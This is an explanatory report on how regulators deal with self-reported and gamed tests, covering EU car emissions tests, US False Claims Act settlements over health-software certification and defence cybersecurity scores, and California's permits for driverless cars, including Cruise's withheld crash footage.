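#### Road tests for pollutants

Since September 2017, new models in the EU have also had to pass a test on public roads. A driver takes the car through towns, through the countryside and along motorways for about 90 to 120 minutes while portable instruments measure the exhaust. By September 2019 the requirement covered most new cars.

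At first, a diesel car could emit 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. Regulators have since tightened this margin, but even the original rule would have stopped a car that emitted ten times the limit in traffic. However, the manufacturer still arranges the approval test and knows the rules for choosing a route.

The road test limits pollutants but not CO2. CleanTechnica reports that the ICCT wanted a comparable limit on the gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions, and EU law still doesn't have one.

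#### A new laboratory cycle

From 2017, a longer and faster laboratory test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), replaced the old cycle and narrowed many of its tolerances. In a 2015 press release, the ICCT had predicted that the gap would reach about 50% by 2020 under the old test and about half that under the new one. It warned that the new test could have its own loopholes and asked for checks on randomly selected production cars.

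Some cars registered in 2018 had official values from the old test and others from the new one, which allows an unusually clean comparison. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, estimate from Spritmonitor data that the average gap was 30% against the old values and about 8% against the new ones. Their method differs from the earlier edition's, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table above. The gap under the new test grew to 12% for cars registered in 2023 but appears to have levelled off in 2024.

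#### Checks after approval

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires national authorities to check cars already on the market. The minimum is one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, or 250 tests for ten million vehicles. Because every copy of a model has the same design and software, one good test can reveal a violation in hundreds of thousands of cars. The regulation also lets the European Commission test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. These powers raise both p and F. However, a maker can still choose which country's authority to apply to for approval.

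Under a separate procedure, national authorities check whether the CO2 values of cars in service match those in their approval documents, and look for strategies that artificially improve test results. The European Commission's *Cars and vans* explains that they must report their findings, which the Commission takes into account when it calculates the maker's average. In August, the European Commission (2026) published a decision on makers' 2024 figures that refers to a vehicle family under this procedure, which suggests that the checks have begun to affect the official totals.

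These checks also cover the coasting values, which Tietge and colleagues had described as otherwise unchecked. The checks mostly repeat the approval test on ordinary cars, so they can expose a prepared prototype but can't correct an unrealistic test.

#### Fuel meters in every car

Since 2021, all new cars with an engine have had to include a meter that records lifetime fuel use and distance. Garages read it when they service the car, and since 2023 inspectors have read it at periodic inspections if the owner agrees. From November 2026, the next emissions standard will require new models to send the data to the maker wirelessly.

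These readings cover millions of ordinary journeys, which a manufacturer can't prepare for. But the manufacturer builds the meter and passes on much of the data, so it still has some control over the evidence. It must demonstrate the meter's accuracy during approval, and the ICCT has suggested that checks on cars in service should also verify the meters.

### Did the gap close?

The gap between official and real-world CO2 emissions for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, became much smaller with the new laboratory cycle but hasn't closed. Using fuel-meter data for almost 8 million cars, Díaz and colleagues found that those registered in 2021 emitted 18% more CO2 than their official figures, and those registered in 2023 emitted 19% more. The Spritmonitor estimates are five to seven percentage points lower, probably because that website has fewer company cars, whose drivers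 tend to go faster and often don't pay for the fuel.

Early fuel-meter data can be misleading. The Commission's first results, which covered 7.2% of cars registered in 2021, put the gap at 23.7% for petrol cars, according to CarExpert's *The green tech that's more than three times dirtier*. Díaz and colleagues got 17.8% from a much larger sample of the same year's cars. They suspect that early samples contain too many expensive models, which are more likely to send data to the maker.

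The gap also differs between makers that took the same test. Averaged over the three years, it was about 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. Some of the difference may come from who buys the cars and how they drive them, but a regulator can now see which makers' figures to check more closely.

From 2018 to 2023, average emissions from new cars fell by 28% in official figures but by an estimated 15% on the road. Excluding fully electric cars, the official figure fell by 16% and the road estimate by just 1%, so nearly all the real reduction came from the switch to electric cars.

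#### Plug-in hybrids

The gap is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which have an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the mains. Díaz and colleagues found that it grew from 265% for cars registered in 2021 to 401% for those registered in 2023, which means the 2023 cars emitted five times their official figure.

Most of this comes from the utility factor, the share of a car's distance that the official calculation assumes it drives mainly on battery power. Navas Gohlke and Gimbert (2025), in *Smoke screen*, report that the formula assumed 84% electric driving where fuel meters showed 27%. If a car emits 160 g/km when running on its engine and nothing when running on its battery, its official figure at 84% electric driving is 0.16 × 160, or about 26 g/km. At 27%, it emits 0.73 × 160, or about 117 g/km, even if every other part of the laboratory test is accurate.

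The assumed share increases with the car's electric range, so a maker can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not anybody charges it. The lower figure also reduces the maker's fleet average. If a maker sells nine petrol cars rated at 140 g/km for each plug-in hybrid rated at 28, its official average is about 129. If the hybrid were counted at the 138 g/km measured on the road, the average would be about 140.

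The newest data, for cars registered up to 2024, came out in September 2026 as European Environment Agency's *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (2026). After cleaning, the dataset covers 9.9 million vehicles, with readings from 58 makers and 22 member states, according to the European Environment Agency. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by a group that campaigns for electric cars, compares the last two registration years:

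| Plug-in hybrids registered in | Official CO2 (g/km) | CO2 on the road (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28 | 138 |
| 2024 | 24 | 145 |

The official emissions figure for plug-in hybrids fell while their actual emissions rose. Conventional cars registered in 2024 emitted 169 g/km on the road, only about a sixth more than plug-in hybrids. The 2024 figure for hybrids is based on about 220,000 cars and could change as more data arrive, but the sixfold difference between official and on-road emissions is much too large for an unusual sample to explain.

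The EU changed the utility factor in 2025 and scheduled another correction for 2027. Cars registered in 2024 predate the first change, so they can't show whether it worked. Transport & Environment reports that the carmakers' association is pushing to cancel the 2027 correction. newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026) reports that a draft in the European Parliament would suspend later corrections.

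### Making the road result count

A fixed test is still useful because it gives comparable results for different cars and lets regulators block a bad model before anyone buys it. Fuel meters provide data only after the maker has sold the car. That delay may be tolerable for CO2, because a regulator can compensate for excess emissions later, but it would not be for a safety defect such as failing brakes.

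So far the meters have mostly provided information. A maker's CO2 fines still depend on the laboratory values, so a large gap between those values and emissions on the road doesn't directly increase its fines. Under EU law, the Commission was to publish a method by 2026 for adjusting makers' results from 2030, and to assess whether this is feasible. Díaz and colleagues want the adjustment to start in 2027. They propose that a maker whose gap has grown face a lower CO2 target in later years, to make up for the extra emissions. This resembles a clawback deducted from future rewards.

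The proposal counters only growth in the gap between official and real-world figures. A maker whose official figures were already far too low in the starting year would keep that advantage over one that began with accurate figures. To remove it, regulators would also have to correct the starting values.

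## US payments for health software and defence work that relied on suppliers' test results

European regulators mostly responded to misleading car tests by changing the tests. The US government can also sue to recover money under the False Claims Act when a supplier's false statement led to a federal payment. It has used the Act against makers of health-record software accused of cheating in a certification test, and against defence contractors accused of overstating their own cybersecurity.

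### The False Claims Act

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army during the Civil War. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money or causes someone else to submit one. It covers almost any request for payment, including requests for milestone payments under the Pentagon's AI agreements. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, but not an honest mistake.

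The simplest false claim is a bill for goods the supplier never delivered, but a bill can also be false because of what it leaves out. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a supplier can be liable if it describes what it provided but doesn't mention that it broke a material requirement, meaning one that would tend to influence the decision to pay. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that doesn't enforce a safety requirement therefore weakens its case against a supplier who lied about meeting it.

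A supplier that loses in court owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. If the government paid $10 million for something worthless, the damages are $30 million. If the whole payment was profit, the supplier gives up that $10 million and pays another $20 million, so by the deterrence formula a false pass stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches one in three. Most cases settle for less than triple damages, and at double damages the chance of detection would have to reach one in two.

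The Act also makes detection more likely by rewarding whistleblowers. A private person can file a sealed complaint on behalf of the government, which then investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the case succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered, according to Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. An employee who has seen the real test results may know more than any auditor, and the supplier can't predict which employee will file a complaint.

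### Health-record software written for the test

In 2009, Congress created a programme of financial incentives and penalties to move doctors and hospitals from paper to electronic health records (Ropes & Gray, 2017). A doctor could collect up to about $44,000 from Medicare over five years, or $63,750 from Medicaid over six. To qualify, the doctor had to use certified software and meet targets such as sending prescriptions electronically.

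Software vendors received none of these payments directly but benefited through sales, since few doctors would buy a system that disqualified them from the programme.

A federal office wrote the certification requirements and published the test procedures in advance. The vendor chose a private certification body from an approved list, paid it, and ran its software through the scripted tests. Once the software passed, doctors could tell the government that they were using a certified product.

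One requirement was that the software identify drugs by standard codes, so that doctors' and pharmacies' systems would always refer to the same medicine. The test used only 16 of these codes. The Justice Department contended that eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, typed those 16 directly into its software instead of enabling it to retrieve any code from the complete database, according to Relias Media's *EHR Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle FCA Allegations* (2017). The software would still have passed the test.

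eClinicalWorks' alleged method was simpler than Volkswagen's, because the company only had to know the test questions in advance, while Volkswagen's software had to detect an emissions test as it was happening. The eClinicalWorks method would also have been easier to catch. If the full database held 10,000 codes, a tester who picked one at random would have had a 99.84% chance of picking one that the software couldn't find.

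The government also alleged that the software could not reliably document diagnostic imaging, and that eClinicalWorks paid at least $392,000 in kickbacks to customers who promoted it (MedCity News, 2017). Other alleged faults were in the software's checks for dangerous drug interactions and its record of what users had done. Such faults could harm patients, and a doctor who trusted the certificate had no particular reason to look for them.

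In May 2017, the Department of Justice announced in *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million* that eClinicalWorks and certain employees would pay to settle the lawsuit. eClinicalWorks admitted no wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. The law firm McDermott explains in *False Claims Act Settlement with eClinicalWorks Raises Questions* that doctors submitted the claims, but the government alleged that eClinicalWorks had caused them to be false. This legal theory lets the government pursue the party that took the test even when someone else received the money.

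#### A customer's technician

The whistleblower, Brendan Delaney, was a software technician who had worked for New York City. He found problems while helping to install the software for the health service at the Rikers Island jail. He sued in 2015, according to Healthcare Dive, and received about $30 million of the settlement, according to Healthcare Innovation's *eClinicalWorks Will Pay $155M to Settle False Claims Act Allegations*.

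Delaney worked for a customer, so he saw how the software handled ordinary patients rather than the scripted test. Fuel logs showed that car ratings were unrealistic in much the same way. But Delaney came forward years after the federal payments had begun, and the discovery depended on one customer's technician noticing the faults and pursuing them.

#### Oversight after the settlement

eClinicalWorks also signed a five-year Corporate Integrity Agreement with the inspector general of the US health department. It had to hire an outside organisation to review its software quality and report every six months. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems and, as the law firm King & Spalding points out in King & Spalding's *Electronic Health Records Vendor Agrees to $155 Million Settlement*, give them free upgrades. Customers who wanted to leave could have their data moved to a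 rival's system without a penalty.

The inspector general enforced the agreement in 2018, fining eClinicalWorks $132,500 for reporting patient safety issues late. However, the company hired and paid its outside reviewer, as Gujarat's plants did with their auditors before the reform. The inspector general could reject the reviewer, which gave some protection that the Gujarat audits lacked.

In September 2017, four months after the settlement, the federal office loosened the certification programme's checks. It let vendors declare for themselves that they met the requirements in 30 of its 55 test procedures, and it stopped enforcing a rule that certification bodies recheck a random 2% of certified products each year. The office wanted to reduce the burden on vendors, and it kept outside testing for functions that exchange data between systems. But random checks were cheap, and they might have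 caught the problems behind the settlement much sooner.

Later settlements included similar allegations:

| Vendor | Year | Settlement | What the government alleged about certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| eClinicalWorks | 2017 | $155 million | Typed the 16 tested drug codes into the software |
| Greenway Health | 2019 | $57.25 million | Altered the version it used for the test |
| Practice Fusion | 2020 | $145 million | Hid that its software did not meet every requirement |
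| NextGen Healthcare | 2023 | $31 million | Used an extra program designed only for the test |

Some of the settlements covered more than false certification, so the amounts are an imprecise measure of how the government punishes it. Practice Fusion's also resolved criminal charges that it took money from an opioid maker to influence doctors' prescriptions, and several others included alleged kickbacks. The later cases mostly concern certifications that vendors obtained before the 2017 settlement, so they don't show that it failed to deter anyone. They do suggest that more than one vendor prepared a product specially for this test.

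### Defence contractors that score themselves

Companies that make parts for the Defense Department often hold sensitive but unclassified information, such as engineering drawings. Under department rules, those that do must meet 110 security requirements written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since November 2020, many contractors have had to enter a score in a department database showing how well they meet the requirements.

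The company starts with 110 points and subtracts 5, 3 or 1 for each unmet requirement, depending on how badly the gap could expose its network. Forty-four requirements are worth 5 points, 14 are worth 3 and 51 are worth 1. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because a company can't calculate a score without one. A company that has the plan but meets no other requirement scores −203.

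Suppose a company meets 104 of the 110 requirements. It loses 5 points for having no two-step login, 3 for never assessing its risks and 1 for each of four minor gaps, such as computers that don't lock when idle. Its score is 110 − 12 = 98.

With two exceptions, the rule gives no partial credit. A company that has secured nine computers out of ten should count the requirement as unmet, but its staff may be tempted to count it as met. Each such decision could seem fairly harmless to the person making it, but twenty of them on 5-point requirements would add 100 points to the score.

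#### MORSECORP

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.

Optimistic rounding can hardly explain a difference of 246 points. A score of 104 is six points below the maximum, and each unmet requirement takes off at least one point, so a company with that score can have at most six unmet requirements. A score of −142 means the company lost 252 points. Failing all 44 of the 5-point requirements would account for 220 of those, and losing the other 32 would take at least 12 more failures, so the consultant must have found at least 56 unmet requirements.

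In January 2023, six months after the consultant's finding, MORSECORP's head of security, Kevin Berich, filed a whistleblower complaint against the company and its chief executive, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. The company agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. The Department of Justice put Berich's share at $851,000.

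According to Alston & Bird, the government alleged that MORSECORP submitted false claims to the Army and Air Force between January 2018 and February 2023. Unlike eClinicalWorks, MORSECORP admitted the main facts. Jack Walbran, a defence contracts lawyer, told Defense and Munitions that the company had admitted to years of non-compliance, an inaccurate score and a failure to correct it. No court decided whether the company had knowingly broken the law.

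In 2021 the department's scoring rule required a contractor to have a score on file but generally set no minimum. MORSECORP could have reported −142 without automatically becoming ineligible for contracts, but its customers would have learned from that score that it was breaking the security terms in its existing contracts. A company can therefore be under pressure to report a good result from a self-run evaluation even when there is no formal pass mark.

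Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes the case as the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its self-assessment after an outside one gave a lower result. This may give contractors a reason to avoid outside assessments. MORSECORP's consultant gave it an honest result, but the government could then use that result to show when the company knew of the lower score. A contractor that never hires a consultant creates no such record. The "reckless disregard" standard is meant to cover that contractor too, but it is harder to prove.

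#### How common are inflated scores?

The available audit evidence suggests widespread non-compliance but doesn't show how often suppliers reported false scores. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) cites a 2019 report by the Defense Department's inspector general, which found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. That finding led the department to create a verification programme. The department only began collecting scores in late 2020, so the 2019 audit couldn't compare reported scores with true ones.

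To measure how often contractors inflate their scores, the department could do what the researchers did in Gujarat and have its own assessment centre re-score a random sample. If the centre instead picks contractors it suspects or whose work is especially sensitive, its results won't show how common inflation is among the rest.

Settlements don't show how many other cases went undetected. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts the MORSECORP settlement as the ninth under a Justice Department initiative that began in 2021, and only the third to focus on compliance with NIST requirements. GAO puts the number of defence suppliers at about 200,000. Many of them hold no sensitive information and many others are surely honest, but with so few settlements, a dishonest contractor has little reason to expect to be caught.

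The cases show different ways to get a high score. The government alleged that Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist. The university's research corporation settled for $875,000 in 2025. An AI developer that tests one version of a model and releases another creates the same kind of problem, because the score, even if real, is for the wrong system.

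On 3 November 2026, the Justice Department announced the newest settlement, which is also larger, with ILC Dover and a related company agreeing to pay $13 million, according to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026). The government alleged that they had stored defence information with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the required standard, went without written security plans for long periods and submitted inaccurate assessments. It did not identify a specific cyberattack or data breach. The government can therefore recover money for a false safety claim before any harm occurs, but without a breach the two sides have to argue about what the missing security was worth.

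### The plan to replace self-assessment

The department's answer to unreliable scores was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2021. CMMC has three levels:

- Level 1 covers basic contract information. The contractor assesses itself each year against 15 requirements.
- Level 2 covers more sensitive information and uses the 110 NIST requirements. For defence-related information, the plan was for an accredited outside firm to assess the contractor every three years. Other contractors would assess themselves.
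- Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most critical unclassified information. The department's own assessment centre checks these contractors.

A contractor must also affirm every year that it still complies, and a false affirmation can support a case under the False Claims Act. Because contractors need the right CMMC level to win an award, the government should find it easier to prove that the requirement is material.

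The department planned to introduce the levels in four phases. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* gives the original schedule:

| Phase | Planned start | Main change | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
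| 4 | 2028 | All applicable contracts | Suspended |

The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 on 13 July 2026, before it began. According to its *About CMMC* page, the programme is "paused in Phase 1" and the department may require only self-assessments for now. Under a memo of 3 September, contracting officers must remove requirements for third-party assessments. Contractors must still protect the information, and the department says it will carry out some assessments itself.

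Under Phase 1, a contractor at Level 2 must meet all the requirements, or score at least 88 with only certain minor gaps and fix those within 180 days. A contractor that honestly reports a score of 70 can therefore lose a contract it could have kept under the old rule. This gives contractors a stronger incentive to inflate their scores than MORSECORP had when it reported 104. The outside check was supposed to follow a year after Phase 1, but the pause has left it without a start date.

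#### Too few assessors

Even without the suspension, Phase 2 might have been hard to carry out. GAO reports that by December 2025 the accreditation body, The Cyber AB, had authorised 92 assessment firms. Another 14 had passed the government's check of their own security but were waiting for authorisation. There were 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead an assessment.

The department estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would eventually need outside certification at Level 2. Over a three-year cycle, that is about 25,500 assessments a year, or roughly 280 for each of the 92 firms and 88 for each qualified leader. The gap between demand and capacity was large, even though not every company would have needed a certificate at once and more assessment firms would probably have entered the market.

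GAO found that the department had not assessed this risk or planned for it. Officials said that they could not control the number of assessors and that they could waive the assessments if necessary. GAO objected that frequent waivers could undermine the programme's purpose, and the department accepted its recommendation to plan for such risks.

The contractor would also have chosen and paid its assessor. CMMC has accreditation, a code of conduct and an appeals process, but certification didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and CMMC doesn't assign assessors at random or pay them centrally. A shortage of assessors might have made them somewhat more independent, since a firm with a long waiting list doesn't need to please any one client, but it would also have pressured them to work quickly.

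#### What the checks would cost

Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the department's suppliers, and many objected to the cost. The department estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type, not including preparation. At a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026, Lyndon Lattie said his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any problems, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that complying would cost small businesses more than $7 billion.

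When the department issued its rule in 2024, it replied that CMMC didn't create most of the cost of better security, because contractors had already agreed to meet the 110 requirements. Only the assessment and affirmation were new. This is a strong reply to a company that had been reporting full compliance. If it needs $100,000 of fixes to pass an outside assessment, its earlier reports were probably wrong. But the reply doesn't answer the complaint about the assessor's fee, which is a much bigger burden for a company with five employees than for one with 5,000.

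By July 2026 the department had largely accepted the objection. It said CMMC was forcing innovative companies out of defence work, and cited reports from the Small Business Administration. BDO's *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension* lists expense first among the four main reasons in the department's memos. Officials insisted they were reducing bureaucracy without weakening security.

The department's request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were largely companies that would have had to pay for the assessments, so their support is weak evidence that self-assessment works.

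The defenders of outside certification also have a stake in it. The Cyber AB, which runs the accreditation system that the pause has sidelined, told the department that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification" and that self-assessment had already failed. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington also argues against loosening the standard. She is a former chief information officer of the department and helped to create the programme.

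Some contractors may still face an outside check because their customers want one. Redspin, which sells these assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026 and found that 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which hire other suppliers for part of the work, said they were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors. Redspin benefits if contractors believe that others are continuing, and companies interested in certification may have been more likely to answer.

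In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's reform task force had since outlined short- and medium-term changes. Lattie told Congress that the task force saw clearer marking of sensitive information as the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Inconsistent markings can lead a supplier to secure a whole package of files when only a few need protection. Better marking would save money without asking more companies to vouch for themselves. But Allison Giddens, co-owner of a manufacturer in Georgia, told the same hearing that engineering drawings can't be neatly divided, because a supplier that heat-treats a part needs the technical details to do the work.

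## California permits for driverless cars

Companies that run driverless cars in California vouch for much of their own safety evidence, as defence contractors do for their cybersecurity. But they get permission in stages, and at each stage the cars drive on public roads, where police and other drivers can see what goes wrong.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed testing with a human safety driver since September 2014. In April 2018 it added one permit for testing with nobody at the wheel and another for public use, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*. The DMV published stricter draft rules in April 2025, about a year and a half after the company Cruise left out an important fact about a crash. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* describes the consultation that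 followed, including a public hearing in San Francisco. The DMV adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026.

### From a safety driver to paying passengers

For cars and other light vehicles, the stages are now:

| Permit | Required first | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| DMV, testing with a driver | Tests in controlled conditions | Test with a trained driver at the wheel, without charging fares |
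| DMV, driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | Test with nobody at the wheel, without charging fares |
| DMV, deployment | 50,000 more miles without a driver | Open the cars to the public |
| Public Utilities Commission, passenger service | The matching DMV permit | Carry passengers, and charge them once it holds a deployment permit |

For the first permit, a company must prove that it can pay $5 million in damages and certify that its test drivers are competent. It must also have tested the cars in conditions that resemble those on the roads it plans to use and "reasonably determined" that the cars are safe there, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the company designs it.

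To remove the driver, the company must report its mileage and the past year's crashes, hard braking and system failures. It must also certify that remote staff can monitor the car and that it designed the system to obey traffic law.

To deploy driverless cars, a company must also certify that it has tested them and "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a signature under penalty of perjury on every plan and report in the application. That makes the mileage total risky to falsify, because a prosecutor could compare it with the cars' logs. The safety certificate is much less risky to sign, because it states the company's opinion, and a prosecutor would have to show that the company didn't hold it.

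The DMV checks that the application is complete, reviews its substance and can ask for more information. It must approve a deployment application if the paperwork is in order and it is satisfied, based on the company's testing, that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". The deployment rules don't include a driving test run by the DMV or an independent evaluator.

The commission's permit lets companies charge fares, which are the main reward tied to approval. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new DMV rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, the commission has its own passenger safety rules but builds on the DMV's permit. A weak DMV review would therefore affect both approvals. In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and its competitor Waymo charge for driverless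 rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite city officials' complaints that the cars got in the way of fire crews.

#### The safety case

Every original application to the DMV must now describe a safety case, the structured argument that Google also uses before some releases of AI models. The argument has to cover five subjects:

- functional safety, or what happens when a part fails
- the safety of the intended function, or what happens when every part works but the system misjudges the road
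- the safety of the AI
- cybersecurity
- daily operations

The company submits a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, supported by a description of the evidence. Unless the DMV asks for more, its reviewers read the applicant's own summary of the test results. The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to. Still, the person who approves the safety case works for a regulator and doesn't profit from sales, which is better than an AI company approving its own safety case.

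### What 50,000 miles can prove

The permits work like a milestone schedule in which finishing one stage lets the company apply for the next. The earlier rules set no minimum mileage. The new minimum of 50,000 miles is not very demanding, since ten cars that each average 100 miles a day will reach it in 50 days. The rules set no maximum number of crashes or system failures, so the DMV has to judge how many are too many.

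A test of that length is good at finding frequent faults. A car that gets stuck once every 1,000 miles will get stuck about 50 times. The driverless stage also tests things a safety driver would hide, such as whether remote staff can get a stuck car moving again.

Driving 50,000 miles provides very little evidence about rare harms. In a 2024 paper, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo estimated that human drivers in the areas Waymo served had about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, a driver would average 0.14 injury crashes in 50,000 miles and would have none about 87% of the time. A car five times as dangerous would drive the same distance without an injury crash about half the time.

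Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one injury crash per 16,700 miles. That limit is more than 20 times the human rate.

Deaths are much rarer still. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. That is 5,500 times California's minimum test mileage for cars. For heavy lorries, which California now also allows, the minimum is 500,000 miles at each stage, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states.

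A larger minimum would not solve this, because no company could drive hundreds of millions of test miles before it had any customers. The practical alternative is to allow a few cars on the road, monitor them and expand slowly. The DMV's rules partly do this by requiring a company with a deployment permit to get new approval and drive another 25,000 test miles before it can enter a new area, use a new type of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

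A new version of the driving software is not on that list, for good reason: requiring 25,000 miles for every update would delay safety fixes. But a deployment permit has no expiry date, so the software on the road may eventually differ greatly from the software that drove the qualifying miles. Those miles must also come from "throughout" the intended domain, but the rules for cars set no minimum mileage in rain, in darkness or on crowded streets.

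### Counting human takeovers

Before 2026, the main public evidence from testing was the annual disengagement report, in which companies stated how many miles they had driven and how often the technology had failed or the test driver had needed to take over for safety. Journalists ranked the companies by the ratio of the two figures.

For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu had the lowest takeover rate, with 6 in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,219. Six takeovers are too few for a useful comparison, because chance alone could produce six from a true rate between about one in 8,000 miles and one in 49,000.

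The companies also drove on different roads. A company could improve its figure by testing on wide, quiet streets, while one that sought out difficult junctions would look worse even though its testing was more useful.

The largest problem was that each company decided which takeovers counted. A cautious driver who takes over early may have prevented a crash or interrupted a car that was driving safely. Google, whose project became Waymo, replayed takeovers in simulation to see what the car would have done without the takeover. This is a reasonable way to learn from a takeover, but the company writes the simulation and benefits when the result is that the car would have been fine. Pressure to report few takeovers could also make test drivers wait longer before they intervene, which is dangerous.

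Companies also had to report less once they moved from testing to deployment. According to SFMTA, testing permits required reports of disengagements and crashes, but the DMV required neither from a company with a deployment permit. The state therefore received less information about the cars just as the public started to ride in them.

The new rules replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that led the human driver to take over. Companies testing with a safety driver must report these failures monthly, regardless of what a simulation predicts would have happened without the takeover, which ends one of the old exclusions. But a failure means a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, so if a driver grabs the wheel because the car is drifting towards a cyclist, the company still has to decide whether that was a malfunction.

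Some other new measures leave less room for interpretation. Companies must report every immobilisation, which happens when a driverless car stops in a live traffic lane, where other motorists usually notice it, and a person has to drive or retrieve it.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

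Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video they saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Its two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver.

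Cruise replied that it had shown officials the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video but that a poor internet connection probably stopped some officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and didn't mention the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive regulators.

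Later that year Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. The report, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the collision but omitted the dragging.

| Date | Authority | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
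| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, with extra reporting and a plan to improve compliance |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 criminal fine, in an agreement that deferred prosecution |

The three payments total about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the suspension was not the only cause. But losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines did, and a company with less to lose would have had little reason to fear fines of this size.

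The omission came to light quickly because several agencies were asking about the same crash, and Cruise had not given all of them the same information. No audit of test results would have revealed the omission. The crash also involved a rare sequence of events that almost certainly would not have occurred in 50,000 miles of testing.

### Powers short of suspension

A regulator that can only suspend a permit may hesitate to do so over a moderate problem. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet during its investigation, and Cruise agreed. Under the new rules, the DMV can order such a cut. It can also shrink the cars' operating area, limit their hours or require a human driver in them again. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*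 (2026) also lists limits on speed and on driving in certain weather.

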